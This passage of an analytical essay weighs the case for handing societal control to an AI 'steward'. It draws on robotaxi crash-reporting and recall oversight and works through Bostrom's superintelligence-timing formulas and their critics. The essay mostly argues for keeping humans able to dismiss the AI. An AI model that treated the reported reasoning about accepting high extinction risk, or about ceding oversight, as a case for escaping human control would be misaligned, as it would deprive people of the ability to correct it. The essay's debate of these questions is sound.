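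Waymo has been much more open, but mostly by choice. American companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can work out how often their cars crash. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of crashes from its reports. China publishes no crash data, and a Berkeley researcher told Understanding AI that censors there take down posts about driverless cars in trouble. IIHS concludes that the American reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

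Street crashes at least have sources of evidence outside the company that runs the car. In Dallas, these were the police, a security camera and the driver of the SUV. For its most serious category, Waymo relies on police reports obtained through public records requests. An AI steward, however, might also run the police, the cameras and the records office.

### From a fleet to a society

Over the period that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places where Waymo's taxis drove 50 million, so researchers could estimate quite precisely what would have happened without the taxis. A society under an AI steward would have no comparison group this close. Researchers could compare it with its own past, but medicine would have improved anyway, or with other countries, but those differ in many other ways. People would also disagree about the benchmark. Driverless cars have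 to beat the average driver, but very bad governments lower the 
average for governments, so an AI could beat that average and still govern worse than a good government such as Denmark's.

Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and it is over in seconds. But many government decisions, such as raising the pension age or closing a rural hospital, help some people at others' expense, and their full effects may take decades to appear. An early fall in deaths would be weak evidence that the steward had made those choices well.

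However, driving and governing are harder to separate than Amodei's distinction suggests. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 mph to 6, faster than a person could have managed, and the child's injuries were minor. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Choosing how slowly to pass a school is a matter of skill for one driver, but a company that chooses for thousands of cars is setting something close to public policy, trading passengers' time against children's safety.

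In this case other people could still overrule the company. NHTSA opened an evaluation, and federal accident investigators at the NTSB began their own inquiry to recommend changes. That June, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Cities can accept some uncertainty about driverless cars because they can take them off the road. Kalra and Paddock thought that test driving alone would never establish in time whether the cars were safe, and concluded that regulation would have to be adaptive. Regulators can adapt the rules only while they have more authority than what they regulate.

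### Regional trials

A supporter of handover could accept all this and propose an experiment to gather the missing evidence. Forty districts might volunteer, and an AI would run the hospitals and water supply for ten years in twenty of them, chosen by lottery. Outsiders would count the deaths, and residents could vote to end the experiment. If it went well, the AI would take on more tasks in more places. The other twenty districts would provide a real comparison group, which most constitutional changes have lacked. People would also be free to move between districts, and where they moved might reveal things about life under the AI that death rates don't measure.

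Such trials would be good evidence of how well an AI runs a water supply, but weaker evidence about disasters. If human governments cause a catastrophe, such as a famine or civil war, once a century on average, then by the same arithmetic as for the cars, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an AI is no worse would take about 300 years without one. Thirty districts could accumulate those years in ten, but only if their risks were independent. If copies of one system ran all thirty, a single flaw might make them all fail at once, as seems to have happened to the taxis in Wuhan, and the trial would provide little more evidence than ten years in one district.

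Even a good result would describe an AI that people could still remove. A trial can't take away that power and remain a trial.

The supporter might reply that people could let AI do more and more of the work while permanently keeping the power to dismiss it. That is close to Amodei's stated position, and the evidence from driverless cars supports it fairly well. But it is no longer handing over control, and the power to dismiss the AI might be hard to keep in practice. When California withdrew Cruise's permit, San Franciscans could still drive themselves or call another taxi. If people had followed the argument to its end and given up driving altogether, the state could not have stopped the cars without halting the city's road traffic, and there would have been no human drivers left to compare them with.

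## Bostrom's calculation: years of life as a reason to launch superintelligence

Any trial takes time, and about 170,000 people die worldwide every day while it runs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from those deaths and asks when people should launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well the people now alive will live. Under many different assumptions, his answer is soon, even if the launch might well kill everybody. He compares the launch to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary human mortality.

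*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his early and influential warnings about human extinction. They disputed its argument at length after he posted it on the online forum LessWrong.

The paper is about when to launch superintelligence and leaves open who should rule afterwards. But someone who wanted an AI steward could do the same calculation for handing over control to it.

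### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average living person has 40 years left. For simplicity, he also assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. If that yearly death rate is *m*, the average remaining life is 1 ÷ *m* years, so 40 years corresponds to a rate of 2.5 per cent.

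Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live an average of about 1,400 more years. He calls this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides, but he told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily".

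Suppose an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. The average person can then expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is better than 40 if:

*x* < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) = 0.971

On Bostrom's figures, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than people can already expect.

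The full rule uses QALYs, which multiply years by a quality weight. Let *m*0 and *q*0 be the death rate and quality weight before the launch, and *m*1 and *q*1 those after it. Without a launch, people can expect *q*0 ÷ *m*0 QALYs. With one, they can expect (1 − *x*) × *q*1 ÷ *m*1. The second number is larger if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) ÷ (*q*1 × *m*0)

If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 98.6 per cent. If quality of life stays as it is now and people gain only 20 years, because ageing turns out to be hard to stop, the acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent. The very high threshold therefore depends mainly on the assumption that medicine can stop ageing.

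### How long to wait

People could launch superintelligence today, never launch it, or wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's second model calculates how long to wait.

If the risk is 20 per cent now and research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains about 5 points and loses little more than 1, and the best delay is over nine years.

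It follows from the paper's formulas that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*0 − *m*1) ÷ (*m*0 + *r*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The table gives this threshold for four speeds of research, along with the best delay for three starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
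|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, but a reader who programmed the model found the error.)

The top row is the most alarming. If safety research is slow, launching is the better choice under the model at any risk below 69 per cent, because so many people would die waiting for a safer system.

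In a more detailed version, research speeds up once a capable enough system exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. The best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause before deploying the system widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the pause lasts between four months and four years in the eight scenarios the paper considers. A pause also allows time for safety tests, but the simulated tests are crude and can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

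### When distant years count for less

The first two models value a year of life in the 31st century as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3 per cent annually, and the pauses in the more detailed version already include this discount. At that rate, people's current 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 years as only 33. Putting these numbers into the original rule lowers the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

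The paper doesn't give that figure, but it follows from the formulas. Bostrom concludes that changes like this one don't change the basic result. This is true if safety research is fast, because the best delays then hardly change. But if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from zero to 29 years. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, it becomes 76 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead.

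But if life after the launch is twice as good, the acceptable risk with discounting goes back up to 72 per cent, and the 29-year delay disappears.

Bostrom also adjusts for the fact that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. Based on studies in health economics, he raises a person's total QALYs to the power of 0.74, so that each additional QALY is worth a little less. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, instead of 35 times. On its own, this adjustment lowers the acceptable risk only to 93 per cent.

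Bostrom's wording of this result differs between the two online copies of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. On LessWrong, the same sentence has "becomes plausible", and a note at the top advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Both copies are labeled "version 1.0", so it isn't certain which is later, but the weaker wording fits the calculations better. In both, he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

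### A worse life that lasts longer

Bostrom's tables cover a life after launch that is as good as the present one, twice as good or ten times as good. The formula also works for a worse life, which people might get from an AI that kept them safe but powerless. The table below extends the calculation to such cases. "Doubled lifespan" means that people live to about 146 on average, which leaves a 33-year-old with 113 more years.

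| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | Doubled lifespan | 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 44% | 65% | 33% |
| Half as good | 94% | never | 29% | never |
| A tenth as good | 71% | never | never | never |

Even if life after superintelligence is only a tenth as good as now, people should accept a 71 per cent risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years of it. Out of 100 people, 71 would die and 29 would live for 1,400 years each, which is worth 140 years at today's quality. Together the survivors would have the equivalent of 29 × 140 = 4,060 years, slightly more than the 4,000 that the 100 people have left now.

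Suppose someone thinks that losing any say in how society is run would make life only half as good. That is an enormous loss, yet it lowers the acceptable risk of death only from 97 per cent to 94. (Standard health questionnaires might not register even that.)

The loss has so little effect because the formula multiplies quality by length. At any quality weight above zero, enough years add up to more than any ordinary life. With 1,400 years on offer, the weight would have to fall below a thirty-fifth of its present value before even a perfectly safe launch stopped being worthwhile. Quality matters much more when the gain is small. Sixty years at half quality are worth 30 good years, fewer than the 40 that people already have, so they should refuse even a perfectly safe launch.

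Discounting has a similar effect because it makes most of the 1,400 years nearly worthless. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, launching is never worthwhile if life afterwards is half as good. So whether longevity can compensate for lost freedom depends heavily on the discount rate, which most people asked to accept the exchange would never have thought about.

Longer lives also mean more suffering if those lives are bad. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out fates worse than death, such as "inescapable servitude" to whoever controls the AI. The formula allows only positive quality weights, but it is easy to extend to negative ones. If a failed launch left everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a year of present life is good, the acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

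### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp devised a well-known example of what follows if enough years of life can outweigh anything. A soul waiting to be born may choose between two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who wrote wonderful music, enjoyed success and good company, and died at 77. The other is that of an oyster, which feels only a faint, pleasant sensation. The soul asks for Haydn's life, but an angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

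If a year as Haydn has a weight of 1 and a year as the oyster has a weight of 0.001, the oyster's life becomes better after 77,000 years, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

One reply is that people who reject the oyster's life are wrong to do so. Nobody can really imagine 77,000 years, let alone millions, and these people may be picturing themselves bored, which an oyster can't be. This reply has some force, but many people who fully accept the point about boredom still don't want to be the oyster.

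John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures suggests another reply, that no amount of the oyster's pleasure is worth as much as music or friendship. But a life very slightly worse than Haydn's and a thousand times longer seems better overall, and repeating that trade eventually leaves only the oyster's faint pleasure. Anyone who wants to stop on the way has to say that, at some point, a tiny loss of quality outweighs any number of extra years, which is strange, though perhaps less strange than choosing the oyster.

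The first few years of oyster life may seem worth something, and later ones less and less. Bostrom's version of diminishing value doesn't capture this, because it applies to the total number of QALYs. The life with the larger total still ranks higher, so the adjustment changes how people should gamble but not which of two certain lives is better. For Haydn's life to rank above a long enough oyster life, the value of years at the oyster's level would need its own upper limit.

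Discounting does prevent the oyster's life from outweighing Haydn's. At 3 per cent a year, even an endless oyster life is worth less than two weeks of Haydn's first year. But discounting gives the right answer for a poor reason, since it would also make the year when he finished *The Creation*, at 66, worth only a seventh as much as his first.

Others reject the idea that a life's value is the sum of its years. Haydn achieved things and developed from a choirboy into a master, and a longer stretch of pleasant sensation can't replace that. This seems right to many people, but it doesn't answer the angel if achievement only adds a fixed number of points to the total, because enough years of pleasant sensation would add more.

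A person living under an AI steward would be much better off than an oyster. Someone with no political power can still love people and write symphonies, so accepting a long life of that kind could be reasonable. Haydn spent decades as a prince's employee. Real people also value length of life highly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That implies a quality weight of at least 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92, and people deciding on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. But the study concerned trading months of life for health, so it doesn't show what the patients would have accepted in place of their freedom, or for how long.

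### A chance for everyone, or death for most

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader of the paper drew the awkward conclusion that a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous. Yet anybody who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no one to carry on, while the second would leave about 250 million survivors from today's population.

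Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and isn't meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It ignores how years of life are distributed among people, and some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everybody had the same chance. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

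The last point is fair, but one can remove the deliberate killing from the example. Suppose a technology would certainly release, as a side effect, a disease that would kill 97 per cent of people. The survivors would get their 1,400 years. It still seems clear that a government should refuse the technology, and the average life expectancy of those alive beforehand doesn't explain why.

### The people who come later

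Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If everyone died at the launch, he would count the years they had left as the loss, but not the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later. He thinks people's concern for their living relatives roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all possible future people. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. People alive now could still expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, while the risk of extinction at launch would fall from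 19 per cent to about 6. That exchange seems worthwhile even for people who care much less about future generations than about themselves.

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that QALYs leave out other things living people want, such as for the world to continue, or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis.

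Bostrom keeps the scope narrow partly for practical reasons. Ethics is complicated, so it may help to examine one view at a time. He doesn't claim that this view is correct or that he would endorse it after considering everything. It could be one of several views in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each plausible view some influence. He had also seen opponents of AI suggest that even a modest risk must shorten people's expected lives, and wanted to show that this doesn't follow. He planned to include an analysis that counted future generations but left it for later work, which he says "might never get done".

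These are respectable reasons to write the paper, and the point about expected lifespans is correct. But critics doubt that readers will remember the limits. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others will take from the paper. He expects that most people would flatly reject a chance of living to 1,000 if it came with even a small risk of an AI apocalypse. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

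Haggstrom's strongest complaint is that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Surgeons ask for a patient's consent even when an operation would raise the patient's life expectancy, and the patient may refuse for any reason. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on LessWrong that one can analyse what is at stake in a choice without deciding who should make it. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches superintelligence. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban.

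### Cured diseases and doubled lifespans

Leaders of AI companies make similar promises without a mathematical model. Haggstrom describes Dario Amodei's vision, in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, of AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei suggests that this could double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Doubling lifespans requires treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself, because curing diseases one by one would not add enough years. Halving death rates at every age adds only about eight years of life, so adding 73 years would take nine successive halvings, a more than five-hundredfold cut. No one has yet shown that any treatment slows or reverses ageing to a large extent in people.

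Drug development is also slow for reasons that intelligence alone may not remove. Most drugs that enter human trials fail because they are ineffective or unsafe, and researchers often can't learn this without giving them to people and waiting. Better predictions of which drugs will work could prevent many failed trials, but they would not shorten a five-year follow-up. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long trials and then reach patients around the world.

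If superintelligence cut mortality to the rate Bostrom assumes, about 16,000 people would die each day in a world of today's size, instead of 170,000. The fall would be easy to see early on, and it would be excellent evidence that the medicine worked. No government could plausibly produce it by rounding up a life table or relabelling deaths, and outsiders could check it by counting funerals.

A trial with 10,000 sixty-year-olds in each group could show within a few years that a drug halved their death rate. That would not yet be evidence that people would live for 1,400 years, or even to 150. Someone who is sixty now would have to live another ninety years to reach 150, and a side effect or a change in the AI's behaviour could appear before then.

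Longer lives would also not show that the AI needed to be in charge. Bostrom compares a world with superintelligence to one without it, so all the medical gains count in favour of launching. Someone deciding whether to hand control to an AI should compare two worlds that both have the new medicine, one in which an AI rules and one in which people can still dismiss it. If people live for 1,400 years in both, *m*0 and *m*1 are equal. If life is also equally good in both, the acceptable risk is zero, and if people would rather have a say, handover is never worthwhile.

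A supporter of handover could answer that only an AI with real authority would prevent wars and disasters. If that raised average life expectancy from 1,400 years to 2,000, the same formula would justify accepting a 30 per cent risk of death to hand over authority, provided that life under the steward was just as good. But the argument would then depend on the additional 600 years, and a cure for cancer would not be evidence that handover would add them.
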